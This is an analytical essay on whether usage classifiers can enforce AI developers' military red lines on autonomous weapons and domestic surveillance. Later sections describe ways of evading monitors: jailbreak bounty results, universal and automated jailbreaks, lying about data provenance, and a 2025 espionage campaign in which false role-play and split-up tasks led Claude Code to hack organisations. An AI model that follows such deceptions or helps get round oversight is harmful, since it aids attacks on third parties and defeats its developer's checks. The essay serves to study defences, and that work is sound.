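OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device. If that were true, OpenAI's cloud-only models could not be part of such a weapon, and the company would not need a classifier to answer most of these questions, such as who approves strikes.

The argument is strong for drones that must find and hit a target with no outside help, because they need all their software on board. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, cutting it off from any data centre. Steering in the last moments before impact also requires corrections many times a second, while a large language model may take several seconds to answer.

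But the directive's definition depends on whether an operator selects the target, not on where the computer is. The work can be split so that a remote model selects the target while simpler software on the drone flies and fires:

1. The drone sends a picture to a server, which takes one second.
2. The model in the cloud chooses a vehicle and returns its coordinates, which takes five seconds.
3. The server sends the coordinates to the drone, which takes another second.
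4. The drone's autopilot flies there, and an ordinary image tracker guides it into the vehicle.

These times are invented, but they illustrate the effect of the delay. A truck driving at 50 km/h travels about 97 metres in seven seconds, so the tracker would have to find it again. A parked rocket launcher would still be in the same place. The system is autonomous because no person selected the target, even though the language model runs in the data centre.

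Anthropic reportedly rejected a cloud-only compromise for this reason. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Atlantic's source close to the negotiations, reports that the company saw the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Networks that include cloud data centres can now coordinate drones on the battlefield. The military will want to keep its drones connected to the most capable models for as long as it can, because the connection makes them more capable. This account is second-hand and comes from a side with a stake in the dispute, but the reasoning is sound regardless of its source.

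Cloud models also have a precedent in targeting. According to Scientific American, Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 through a Palantir platform with cloud security up to the "secret" level. Little more than a year later, Claude was part of the system that suggested targets in Iran. Public accounts don't specify exactly where that copy of Claude ran, but a language model doesn't need to be inside the missile to rank targets for a strike.

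The Pentagon has also looked for ways to connect language models to drones more directly. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* describes a six-month contest, opened early in 2026, with a $100 million prize for swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken commands. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered. Anthropic submitted a proposal while negotiating with the department over its red lines, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's entry was among the successful ones, but that the company withdrew after an internal ethics review.

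OpenAI took part in a US drone swarm trial through two defence companies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that its technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions for the drones, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targets (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026).

When a model translates a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions for drones, its role in the weapon depends on what the other software does. A commander might say "hit the launchers on the ridge". If the commander has already marked three particular vehicles on a screen, the model is passing on a person's selection. If the drones have to work out which vehicles on the ridge are launchers, the commander has named only a class of target, and the swarm is autonomous under the directive. The spoken words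 and the digital instruction could be the same in both cases.

Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in 2025, makes a similar criticism in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. She writes that the word "direct" in OpenAI's red line needs clarification, and she expects the company to accept a place for its models inside autonomous weapon systems and look for a permitted role there. She infers this from public wording, not from inside knowledge of the contract. She thinks a company that judges one component apart from the rest misunderstands how people and machines share authority in war, and she calls the trigger the part of such a weapon that involves the least AI.

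Shoker also mentions that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the use of the company's open-source models in the drone trial would have to comply with its usage policy. This detail further weakens the cloud argument, because anyone can download an open-source model and run it on their own hardware, where none of OpenAI's classifiers would read its exchanges. The cloud-only promise is part of the classified contract and doesn't cover models that OpenAI has already released.

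When a model runs only in the cloud, every request passes through servers where OpenAI runs its safety stack, so the company can log the request, score it with a classifier and cut off the customer. The classifier is still needed, because a remote model can select a weapon's target.

### What a classifier could catch

Some deployers would leave plain evidence in the text. The standing instructions at the top of a prompt often explain what the software around the model does, because the model works better with that information. If a deployer writes there that a launcher will fire at the highest-ranked vehicle without waiting for an operator, the deployer has described an autonomous weapon. A classifier should be able to recognise that description, and it would catch teams that had misunderstood the rules or never read them.

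A classifier can also find evidence in the model's tools. A model acting as an agent gets a list of functions it can call, with each function's name and required inputs. A function called "release weapon" that takes coordinates shows that the model is connected to a weapon, which the text of a ranking request doesn't show. If the function also requires an approval number, a classifier can check that the model supplied one, but not whether an officer issued it. A deployer who wants to hide the connection can rename the function "update record" and have other software release the weapon.

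The timing of requests can also help, but using it requires a monitor that compares many exchanges. Requests that arrive every two seconds all night come from a program. That is weak evidence of an autonomous weapon, because the program may be working through old drone footage or filling a queue that officers will read in the morning. The requests are more suspicious if each one reports the result of the last strike and asks for the next target, with only a few seconds in between.

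The second clue can add much more than the first, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one in 100 automated streams of requests on a network drives a weapon without approval. All of these prohibited streams run at machine pace, but so do 30% of the permitted ones, so machine pace raises the probability of a violation from 1% to only about 3%. The second clue is a strike report that follows within five seconds of a recommendation. If this happens in 80% of the prohibited streams and in 0.1% of the permitted machine-paced ones, mostly during exercises, the probability rises to about 96%. That would easily justify a call to the customer. But the classifier loses this clue if the deployer keeps strike reports out of the prompts, which it could do for ordinary reasons of secrecy.

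A developer can detect misuse more easily when the user has no legitimate reason to choose military targets. Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. On a public service, a request to help locate American warships for an attack is suspicious regardless of how the answer would be used. But on the US military's own network, a request to help plan an attack on ships may be part of the user's job.

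The speed of requests may soon be a weaker clue there too. NDTV reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced in June that the department was building an "interoperable network of AI agents" to help with battle management and targeting. He said human judgement would remain at the centre of every targeting decision. When agents send most of the requests to other agents, a request every two seconds with nobody at a keyboard will be normal.

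## Can a classifier tell whose data a model is analysing and how it was obtained?

To enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, a developer needs to know what happens after the model answers. For a ban on mass domestic surveillance, it also needs to know what happened before the request, when someone gathered the data. Whether an analysis of personal records crosses that line depends on four facts:

- whether the people in the records are US persons, a legal category made up mainly of citizens and permanent residents
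- how the customer got the records
- whether the people in them agreed to that
- whether the analysis is part of monitoring on a mass scale

Suppose an analyst pastes these invented rows into a prompt and asks where each person probably lives and works:

| Name | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Reyes | 1140 Linden Avenue, Columbus, Ohio | 3 March, 23:40 |
| Dana Reyes | County courthouse, Columbus | 4 March, 08:55 |
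| Jonas Weber | County courthouse, Columbus | 4 March, 09:02 |

A model can infer that Reyes probably lives on Linden Avenue and either works at the courthouse or had business there. It can infer much less about the four facts:

| Fact | What the rows reveal | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| US person | Both people were in Ohio | Whether Weber is a German visitor or was born in Columbus |
| Acquisition | Almost nothing | Whether the customer bought, demanded, stole or recorded the data |
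| Consent | Nothing | Whether Reyes agreed to anything, and to what |
| Mass monitoring | This request covers two people | How many other requests there are, and what the answers are for |

Real files often contain more clues. American phone numbers and postcodes suggest American subjects. A column of advertising identifiers, the codes advertisers use to recognise a phone, suggests that the data came from apps. The analyst may also write in the prompt that the office bought the file from a broker. A classifier should use all these clues, but they can easily disappear without any intent to deceive, for instance when a technician deletes unused columns to save space.

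### One file with three histories

Imagine a retailer's app records where customers' phones go, after the customers agree to receive offers from nearby shops. The retailer keeps the file and sells a copy to a data broker, a company that trades in personal records. The broker sells a copy to a US military command. A foreign intelligence service steals another copy, and American counter-intelligence officers later find it on that service's computers. Three analysts now have the same file, and all three ask a model to list the address where each phone spends most nights.

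| | Retailer's own records | Purchase from a broker | Intelligence collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The retailer's planner | An analyst at the command | A counter-intelligence analyst |
| Why | To choose sites for new shops | To learn where thousands of protesters live | To learn which US officials the foreign service could find |
| What the customers agreed to | Offers based on location | Perhaps resale, somewhere in the terms | Nothing relevant |
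| Does it cross the red line? | No | Yes | Probably not |

Amodei, who set Anthropic's red line against mass domestic surveillance, explicitly supports lawful counter-intelligence work, so he would presumably allow the last use. A classifier that reads only the exchange must give all three requests the same score. Account data would distinguish the retailer from the government, but might not distinguish two analysts on the same government network.

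*Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began buying access to phone locations through a broker called Venntel in 2018. The data came from weather, shopping and video game apps, and the agency used it to follow phones near the southern border. A row with only a position and a time doesn't show which type of app collected it.

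Data brokers can also hide where data came from. A 1986 US law prohibits phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies, but it doesn't cover brokers, which barely existed when it passed. A company can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can resell it to the government. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) compares this to laundering.

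Even the buyer may not know the original source. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies, tells them in its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) to make "reasonable efforts" to find out who first produced the data they buy and how. For sensitive data, they need do so only as far as operational security allows. An agency can read the contract and call the seller, yet it still needs this instruction, so a classifier that sees only the rows of data has little chance of working out where they came from.

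It's also unclear how much force the framework still has. ODNI's *Policies* page still listed it in March 2026, but with a note that the agencies' policies were under review. FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’* reports that law enforcement agencies have published no similar rules. In November, *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) called on Congress to make these agencies disclose what they buy.

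### Buying what the police would need a warrant to demand

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they get days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it held that getting a few hours of location data from Google is also a search, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The police in *Chatrie* had looked for a bank robber using a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data on the phones that were in a certain area.

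The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Justice Kagan, writing for a majority of six, said people do not give companies private information to pass freely to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The court did not decide whether this particular warrant was reasonable. It sent that question back to the appeals court, according to *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026).

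In both cases, the government demanded the data. The intelligence agencies have treated data they buy differently. The ODNI Senior Advisory Group (2022), a panel that studied these purchases for the Director of National Intelligence, pointed out that the kind of location data *Carpenter* protects is openly on sale for millions of Americans, and that the agencies can buy it because anyone else can. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchases. The panel took no position on whether the DIA was right, but suggested theories that might support its reading. One was that the seller shares its customer's interest in the data and can consent to the sale without the customer.

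*Chatrie* may change this. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) answers "Maybe" when asking whether the government can still buy personal data from brokers. A court could thus make a purchase unlawful while the file stayed the same, and a classifier trained to recognise lawful analysis would have no way to detect that the law had changed.

Senator Tom Cotton argued at a hearing in March 2026 that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it too when that helps to find a child molester or a cartel leader. The ODNI Senior Advisory Group accepts that the data is valuable and that foreign governments can buy it, but thinks the meaning of "publicly available" has changed. When President Reagan's government wrote the basic rules for intelligence work in 1981, people understood the phone book and the newspaper to be public, and could usually keep themselves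 out of both. Brokers now sell information about nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once obtain only by targeting a particular person, if at all.

Cotton's argument applies best to a search for one suspect. It applies less well when an agency buys data on everyone's movements and looks for suspects afterwards, which is the use both companies' red lines are meant to stop.

### The clause of 2 March

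OpenAI's first published contract terms with the Department of War prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. That wording was weak because the department could argue that almost any internal rule constrained its monitoring. On 2 March 2026, OpenAI added a clause under which, "consistent with applicable laws", the system shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the same clause, the department "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data that it buys.

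The clause is broader than OpenAI's red line in one respect. It doesn't contain the word "mass", so deliberately tracking a single American would breach it. In other respects, its reach depends on how a lawyer interprets a few words.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, tried reading them as an "evil" government lawyer would. His comments appear in a survey of the dispute by the blogger Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. The imaginary lawyer argues as follows:

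1. "Surveillance" has a special meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the clause cites. There it means using a device to acquire the contents of communications. Analysing location records that the government has bought is therefore not surveillance.
2. "Tracking" implies following a particular target over time. Asking who in Tulsa visited a mosque and then booked a trip to New York has no particular target, so it isn't tracking.
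3. "Monitoring" also implies persistence, so a search that someone runs once isn't monitoring.
4. "The Department understands this limitation to prohibit" must mean something weaker than "this limitation prohibits".

The argument about "surveillance" is the easiest to answer. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", not "surveillance" alone, and the clause explicitly mentions commercially acquired data. If analysing such data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, that mention would have no effect, and courts usually try to avoid reading a contract that way. The arguments about tracking and monitoring are harder to answer. A court could accept that the clause allows one-off searches of bought data and still give the mention of such data some effect, because the clause would still prohibit using it to follow a named person for months.

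Carson did not predict that the government would take this position. He asked whether it was realistic and answered "Maybe", and he thought the clause would be a welcome improvement on current law if both sides applied it in good faith. But officials have used ordinary words in special senses before. Astral Codex Ten recalls that a Director of National Intelligence answered "no" under oath when asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any data on millions of Americans. By the government's definition, the agency "collected" data only when it searched its database, not when it added data to it.

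The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create another gap. Jeremy Howard, an AI entrepreneur, shared an informal opinion from the head of a law firm, who was surprised that the clause doesn't cover recklessness or negligence. Intent is harder to prove than either. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that lawyers and OpenAI employees worried that the government could still surveil Americans "incidentally". For example, an agency might analyse the contacts of 1,000 foreign suspects and end up with files on 20,000 Americans it never set out to study.

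OpenAI takes the words in their ordinary sense. It wrote in its announcement that the clause "makes explicit" that the department will not use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of US persons, with or without purchased data. OpenAI didn't define "surveillance" or "intentionally" there, and it published the announcement at the same time as the clause, so it wasn't responding to Carson. Charlie Bullock, another commentator whom Zvi quotes, considered the wording a significant improvement but thought nobody could be sure of its effect without the full contract.

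As with the weapons clause, OpenAI would have to choose a reading before it could train a classifier. The question about the mosque in Tulsa should be labelled a violation on OpenAI's reading and permitted on the imaginary lawyer's. Labels based on the text also couldn't fully capture intent, because an analyst who collected data on 20,000 Americans by accident could send the same prompts as one who meant to collect it.

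### The phrase about bulk data

Purchased data had already been a sticking point in Anthropic's negotiations with the department. According to Amodei's leaked memo, the department offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei wrote that the phrase "exactly matched" the scenario that worried Anthropic most, and that he found the request very suspicious. Zvi similarly reports that Anthropic offered late in the talks to allow work under FISA, while the department insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. He relies partly on private sources, and warns that they could be mistaken or lying.

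This account comes mainly from one side. OpenAI reports that the department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. Both accounts could be true if the department doesn't count analysing purchased data as surveillance.

Oddly, the department accepted a clause from OpenAI that mentions purchased data, only days after it reportedly refused Anthropic's phrase. Bullock was also puzzled, and wondered whether the department cared less about the wording than about Anthropic's leaders. Or its lawyers may have thought OpenAI's clause was easier to comply with, because "deliberate surveillance" requires a purpose, whereas Anthropic's "analysis of bulk acquired data" applies to what an analyst does with a file, whatever the reason.

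Anthropic's phrase would also have been easier for a classifier to apply. A prompt usually shows that the customer wants an analysis, and often that the file is large. The classifier would still have to guess how the customer acquired the file, but not what anyone intended.

### Who counts as a US person

The DIA has sorted American data from foreign data before. In a paper sent to Congress in January 2021, which the ODNI Senior Advisory Group quotes, the DIA said it received phone location data from around the world that another agency had bought with DIA funding. The vendor didn't label the data as American or foreign, so the DIA picked out the US location points as they arrived and put them in a separate database. Its staff could search that database only with approval from the agency's lawyers, oversight office and senior leaders.

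A computer can do well at sorting location points by whether they fall inside the United States. But the surveillance clause protects people rather than places. For example, a German tourist's phone in Ohio produces US location points, and an Ohioan's phone in Berlin produces foreign ones.

Suppose a file covers 100,000 phones in Berlin, 1,000 of which belong to US persons. A classifier that labels every phone foreign is right 99% of the time but misses every US person. Using names would help a little, but errors would still be frequent, and they would fall unfairly on US persons with foreign-sounding names, whom the classifier would more often mistake for foreigners.

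The NSA faces the same question under Section 702 of FISA, which lets it collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. It may target only people it reasonably believes are outside the United States and are not US persons. An analyst has to make and document that judgement for each email address or phone number, using whatever the agency knows about the user from tips, earlier reports and technical records.

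These analysts still make mistakes. In its 2014 report on Section 702, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, described a Justice Department check of one year of decisions. In 0.4% of them, the user turned out to be a US person or to have been in the United States when the collection began. At that rate, 100,000 decisions would include about 400 errors. The figure is old and includes only errors that somebody later discovered.

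A classifier is unlikely to match the analysts' low error rate of 0.4%. The analysts studied one account at a time, searched outside records, and could correct themselves once the messages started to arrive. A classifier has to judge a row in a file, perhaps one of millions, without looking anything up.

The advisory group notes that purchased records can help an agency establish a target's "foreignness", since months of movements reveal more about where somebody lives than a single sighting does. If a developer gave its classifier more data by demanding proof that the people in a file were foreign, the agency might therefore look more closely at all of them, including the Americans.

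### Consent to what?

App users often agree to share their data without knowing it. The permission can be buried in hundreds of pages of terms and conditions, according to FedScoop. Even a file with "yes" in every row of a "consent" column would not show what each user had agreed to. The user may have agreed to let a weather app read the phone's location, to let the app's owner share it with advertisers, or to let anyone buy it. Few people who share their location to get a local forecast expect an immigration agency to use it.

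Real consent can make an intrusive analysis acceptable. The DIA has at least considered buying social media reports on people seeking a security clearance, according to the ODNI Senior Advisory Group. An officer might ask a model to summarise a consenting applicant's posts, foreign contacts and political views. The same request about someone who had merely attended a demonstration would be surveillance, though the two prompts might differ only in the name.

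The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory, called contextual integrity, that explains why the same information can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. She set it out in the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later in a book. On her account, privacy doesn't mean keeping information secret. It means that information flows in ways that suit the setting it came from. In the developed version of the theory, five things describe a flow:

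- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality, sale or legal compulsion

A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. The subject and the information are the same in both cases, but the recipient is different. Likewise, someone can properly share their phone's location with a weather app to get a forecast, but the app acts improperly if it sells that location to ICE.

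Contextual integrity gives a developer a useful list of questions, but it doesn't settle all of them. Cotton evidently thinks that a government purchase of data is a proper flow whenever a private purchase would be, while privacy campaigners think the recipient's power to arrest people matters. Someone would have to decide which norm the classifier should enforce.

Researchers have tested whether language models can apply such norms. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Mireshghallah and colleagues gave models situations based on Nissenbaum's theory, from simple questions about how sensitive a fact is to stories in which a character has to keep a secret. In settings where people would not have revealed private information, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time. *PrivacyLens* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their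 behaviour when writing emails or messages for a user. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%.

Those models are now several generations old, and current ones probably do better. But the researchers wrote the test situations themselves, so the prompt could state who was sending the information, who would receive it and what the person had been promised. The results measure how well a model judges a flow of information when it knows these details. A use-policy classifier on a government network normally sees the type of information and something about its subject, but the prompt often leaves out the original sender and the terms on which the information was shared. A classifier with better judgement would still lack those details.

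### Harmless questions that add up to a profile

The last of the four facts, whether an analysis is part of mass monitoring, often depends on more than any single exchange. ODNI (2024) acknowledged in a public statement that data that seem "not especially sensitive" on their own can raise significant privacy concerns when combined. Its framework for purchased data counts activities as sensitive when they establish a "pattern of life" over an extended period.

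Suppose an agency has the locations of a million phones in one city, without names, and its analysts send these questions in separate exchanges:

1. Which phones spend most nights on the 1100 block of Linden Avenue? The answer lists 40.
2. Which phones are at the courthouse on most weekdays? The answer lists 900.
3. Which phones were at a particular church on at least three Sundays this spring? The answer lists 300.

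A traffic planner could ask any of these. But the agency's own software can compare the lists, and if their members were unrelated, the number of phones expected on all three by chance would be:

1,000,000 × (40/1,000,000) × (900/1,000,000) × (300/1,000,000) ≈ 0.00001

If one phone appears on all three lists, it almost certainly belongs to someone who lives on that block, works at the courthouse and attends that church. An analyst may then be able to find the person's name in a property register or a staff list, without using the model.

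The New York Times obtained more than 50 billion location points from the phones of over 12 million Americans and, with the help of public information, needed only minutes to identify some of them by name. The ODNI Senior Advisory Group cites this in its report and adds that the journalists could follow President Trump's movements through a Secret Service agent's phone. The group also warns that an agency could use such data to identify everyone who attended a protest.

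The breadth of surveillance is as hard to detect as its depth. If an agency sent one unremarkable request for each resident of a city, as described earlier, a monitor that kept the account's history might notice the repetition. But the agency could avoid sending the model any records by asking it to write a database query that finds where each device spends most nights. The exchange would contain a few column names and a dozen lines of code, with no names of people or places and nothing to suggest that the people are American. The agency could then run the code on data from a hundred million phones. A retailer's planner or a student of urban transport might want the same code.

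### A stricter rule that needs fewer facts

A developer could forbid uses that a classifier can recognise without guessing where the data came from. On a military network, for instance, the developer could block every request to use phone locations inside the United States to work out where people live, work or worship. The classifier wouldn't have to determine whether the data were bought, whether the phones' owners had consented or whether any of them were foreign.

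The inconvenience of a block depends on how often the customer has a good reason to make such a request. The DIA's paper to Congress gives one of the few indications of this. In two and a half years, the agency gave permission to search its database of US phone locations only five times. If legitimate searches were equally rare elsewhere, blocking every such request and letting users appeal to a person would inconvenience hardly anyone. But the DIA has strict approval rules, and OpenAI's contract excludes the department's intelligence agencies, so other users might need such data more often.

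The rule would also have to allow work that looks similar. Intelligence agencies use purchased location data to study how populations move after natural disasters, which can help relief teams decide where to send supplies. A classifier could probably learn to separate counts of people per district from lists of individual homes, because the difference is visible in the answer. It would still miss the request for general-purpose code, which contains no American locations to recognise.

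## How well does the monitor withstand people who try to deceive it?

Even honest users leave out many of the facts that decide whether a use crosses a red line. A user who knows about the classifier can also mislead it on purpose. They can disguise prohibited content, so that a question about making a weapon, or the answer to it, looks harmless. They can also lie about a prohibited use, for instance by telling the model that everyone in a file of phone records has agreed to take part in a study.

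To train their probes, Wu and Wei placed harmful requests and harmless look-alikes inside 261 known disguises. They kept every label the same, because a disguise doesn't change what the user is asking for. A statement about the data, however, would change the label if it were true. For example, the analysis would be permitted if the people in the file had agreed to the study. A good enough classifier can therefore recognize the content of a disguised request, but if the user describes the data falsely, the rest of the text may contain nothing unusual to detect.

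### What Anthropic's paid testers found

The most detailed public tests cover attempts to disguise misuse. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack ("red-team") four versions of its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues gave the testers eight questions about such weapons and asked them to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

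Language models scored the answers. For each question, they listed the key points in the answers of a model without safeguards, then counted how many of those points a tester's answer contained. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as high as that model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues called a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

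| System | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Strategies that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 1 |
| Cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. On the first version, the testers estimated that the four strategies that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours each. The one such strategy against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

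Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system that worked on all eight questions. However, they define a universal jailbreak elsewhere in the paper as one that works on most of the questions in a domain. The one vulnerability testers found worked on at least six of the eight, so it was a universal jailbreak by that definition. Their result still has some value, because someone trying to build a weapon may need all of their questions answered.

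The paid testers in the bounty programme sent the cascade 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a strategy that gets every question answered. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid testers sent the production system only about a third as many queries, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak there is weak evidence that experts would also fail.

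### What the rate per thousand queries measures

The production system's rate of 0.00505 per thousand, or about one in 198,000, is the rate at which testers discovered working strategies. It is not the share of prohibited exchanges that get past the classifier, because anyone who has a working strategy can use it again. Suppose an attacker sends 198,000 queries before finding a strategy that works on six questions out of eight, then uses it for 1,000 more questions of the same kind. The attacker should get about 750 answers, a miss rate of 75% on those questions.

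The rate also depends on how the testers work, because one who sends a thousand small variations on an idea adds far more queries than one who thinks for a day and sends five. The production system's testers averaged about 114 queries an hour, or one every half-minute, so many of their queries were probably quick variations.

A single discovery is also very little data. If the production system had been as weak as the first version, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been as weak as the cascade, that chance would have been 48%. These calculations assume that discoveries are independent, which they may not be, since one good tester can find several. The production system probably resists attacks better than the first version did, but this data isn't enough to show that it resists them better than the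 cascade.

For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and let testers practise on the old ones with the scoring lists in front of them. This should have made attacks easier, so the low rates are stronger evidence that the monitor works. But Anthropic also raised the top reward and cut the rewards for strategies that answered fewer questions. A tester who could answer only six had less reason to report it, which weakens that evidence.

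The test probably understates the protection in one respect, because testers could carry on after being refused. Anthropic counted only the queries of users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. The production system must therefore have refused testers more than 9,900 times in all. A member of the public refused at that rate would stand out in any count of flags per account, and could lose the account long before finding a strategy that worked. However, a patient attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts.

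### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

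The effort needed to get past the safeguards had risen sharply for some systems, however. AISI compared the protection against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Seven hours is less than a day's work for a professional, but it may deter a curious amateur, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. AISI didn't name the systems, so the comparison doesn't show that any one developer improved this much.

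Automated attacks make the hours experts spend trying to break a classifier a less useful measure of its robustness. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, an attacker needs computing power and access to the model more than skill. The 1,736 hours that Anthropic's testers spent don't show how well its production system would withstand such a tool. A developer can train a classifier against a known attack, as Anthropic did after Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, but it can't measure the classifier's protection against undiscovered techniques.

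AISI also found that progress was uneven. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of harm than for biological misuse, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives an example from the institute's own testing, in which finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

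AISI has found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. In a public competition to attack AI agents, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. AISI thinks protection depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into building and testing it. A developer that has spent years on biology safeguards therefore can't assume that its surveillance classifier will be any good.

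### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best evidence on false descriptions comes from a real attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group, and it confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

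The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, and it considers the role-play the key to getting Claude to take part despite that training.

Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025. It attributes the detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack, but doesn't specify whether a classifier, a count of requests or a person flagged it. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, which no human tester could do by hand. The company then spent ten days investigating the operation's extent, and banned accounts as it identified them.

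Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, says in an account of a congressional hearing that the campaign was detected within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, which it considers fast. That is still slow compared with the attack. In one example from Anthropic, Claude took two to six hours to break into a database, copy it and sort the contents by their value to a spy. Even at six hours each time, it could have done this 56 times in a row over two weeks.

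The case partly supports Amodei's claim, in a memo quoted by The Decoder, that misinforming a model about its data can be enough to get past its safeguards. The operators got a well-trained model to attack real organisations by giving it a false account of the purpose, though this wasn't quite as easy as he suggested, because they also had to build the software that split up the work. But Anthropic eventually caught them through wider monitoring that covered more than one exchange.

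It might be easier to lie about a file of phone records than about a hacking campaign. The operators had to keep up their story while Claude explored other people's networks, where it could have found evidence that the story was false. An analyst who gives a model a file needs only one false sentence about where the records came from, and the model may have nothing to check it against.

A developer could test this directly by taking requests that its classifier blocks when the prompt describes the data truthfully, replacing the description with a false one, and counting how many now pass. Anthropic's red-teaming couldn't measure this, because its eight questions are off limits no matter who asks them or why.

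### Borrowed accounts and half-true stories

Account details might expose a false story, but later cases suggest that they can be misleading too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals stole a business's keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that checked who owned the account would have found a legitimate business.

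Another attacker claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws, while also breaking into and extorting the same companies. This person could truthfully have told Claude that both companies paid for such reports. A developer that checked would have confirmed this and still been wrong about the attacker's purpose.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. Its monitor evidently catches people regularly, but nobody can calculate its catch rate without knowing how many it missed. The number of bans also doesn't show how many of the accounts a classifier could have found without the investigators.

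### Why results on weapons may not carry over

In Anthropic's weapons tests, a classifier could detect a disguised question from the model's answer. When a user lies about where a file came from, the response is an ordinary analysis of the file, so the classifier can't use it to detect the lie.

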